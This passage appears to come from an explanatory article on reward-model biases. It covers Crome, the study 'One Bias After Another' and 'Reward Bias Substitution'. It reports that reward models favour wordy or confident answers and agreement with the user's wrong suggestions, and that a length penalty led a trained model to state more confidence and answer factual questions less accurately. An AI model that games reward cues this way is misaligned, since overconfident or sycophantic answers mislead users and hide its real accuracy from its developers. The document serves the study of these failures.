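A more direct test of the claim about unnamed cues used 23 changes that should not affect a response's quality, such as paraphrasing, odd punctuation and irrelevant text. Crome had not trained on these changes specifically, and with Gemma-2-9B it was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of them. Much of this advantage came from Crome already being more accurate before the changes. Relative to their accuracy on RewardBench, Crome lost 19.8% on the altered data and RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome was only slightly less sensitive to the changes.

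In best-of-N selection on harmful prompts, Crome also let through fewer harmful answers than the other reward models, and its advantage grew with N. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at a similar level.

These results support the claim that Crome can reduce the effect of some cues without a list of them, but not that it covers every cue. The tie pairs teach the reward model to ignore length when both responses are irrelevant, but a reward model that added a length bonus only to relevant responses would also satisfy those pairs. The rewritten pairs might correct this, unless adding detail also makes the better version longer. Crome still needs information about the task, which here comes from the language model's list of quality attributes. If that list leaves out a core feature or includes a spurious one, training will reinforce the mistake.

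### What current reward models still favour

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now choose training data to counter it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). The older model favoured wordy answers. Several of the newer ones had overcorrected and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy than when it was concise.

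Other cues affected all five reward models. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The reward models also preferred a wrong answer when the user had suggested it, on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model.

Scores also correlated with how closely a response resembled a particular language model's style. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A developer who switches language models may therefore see scores change because of style alone.

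Fein and colleagues tried erasing the cues with mean projection. They found the direction for length using pairs of wordy and concise correct answers, so this method also needs a named cue. In best-of-64 tests, projection reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. It also reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty. It did not solve the problem of agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other errors.

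### When one cue replaces another

Removing a length bonus leaves a language model with the same incentive to raise its score in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by training a small language model with a current reward model and a length penalty:

reward = score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. Raising λ from 0 to 8 had these effects:

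| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only this accuracy and length would have considered the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which indicates that the penalty caused the changes. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already favour confident answers.

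The researchers also retested an existing method that adjusts scores for length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the adjustment. ODIN's overall correlation was also low, but among responses to the same prompt it still favoured longer ones.

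Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can rule out this kind of failure, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. Their proof describes four cases with the same test data, reward model and repair, but different starting language models. After training, the repair works in one case. In the other three, it improves quality but strengthens another cue, replaces one cue with another without improving quality, or overcorrects and lowers quality. The fixed test gives the same result in all four cases because it contains none of the responses the models write after training.

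A developer therefore has to train or select with the repaired reward model, then measure both quality and other cues in the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeating the test with at least two starting models. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had all of this evidence. One of those repairs, the projection method by Fein and colleagues, improved results for four of the five reward models in the new tests.

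The same test would apply to Crome, but Crome's claim is harder to check because it covers cues that nobody has named. Measuring confidence or agreement after training can show whether those cues have grown stronger, but an unmeasured cue could still replace them.
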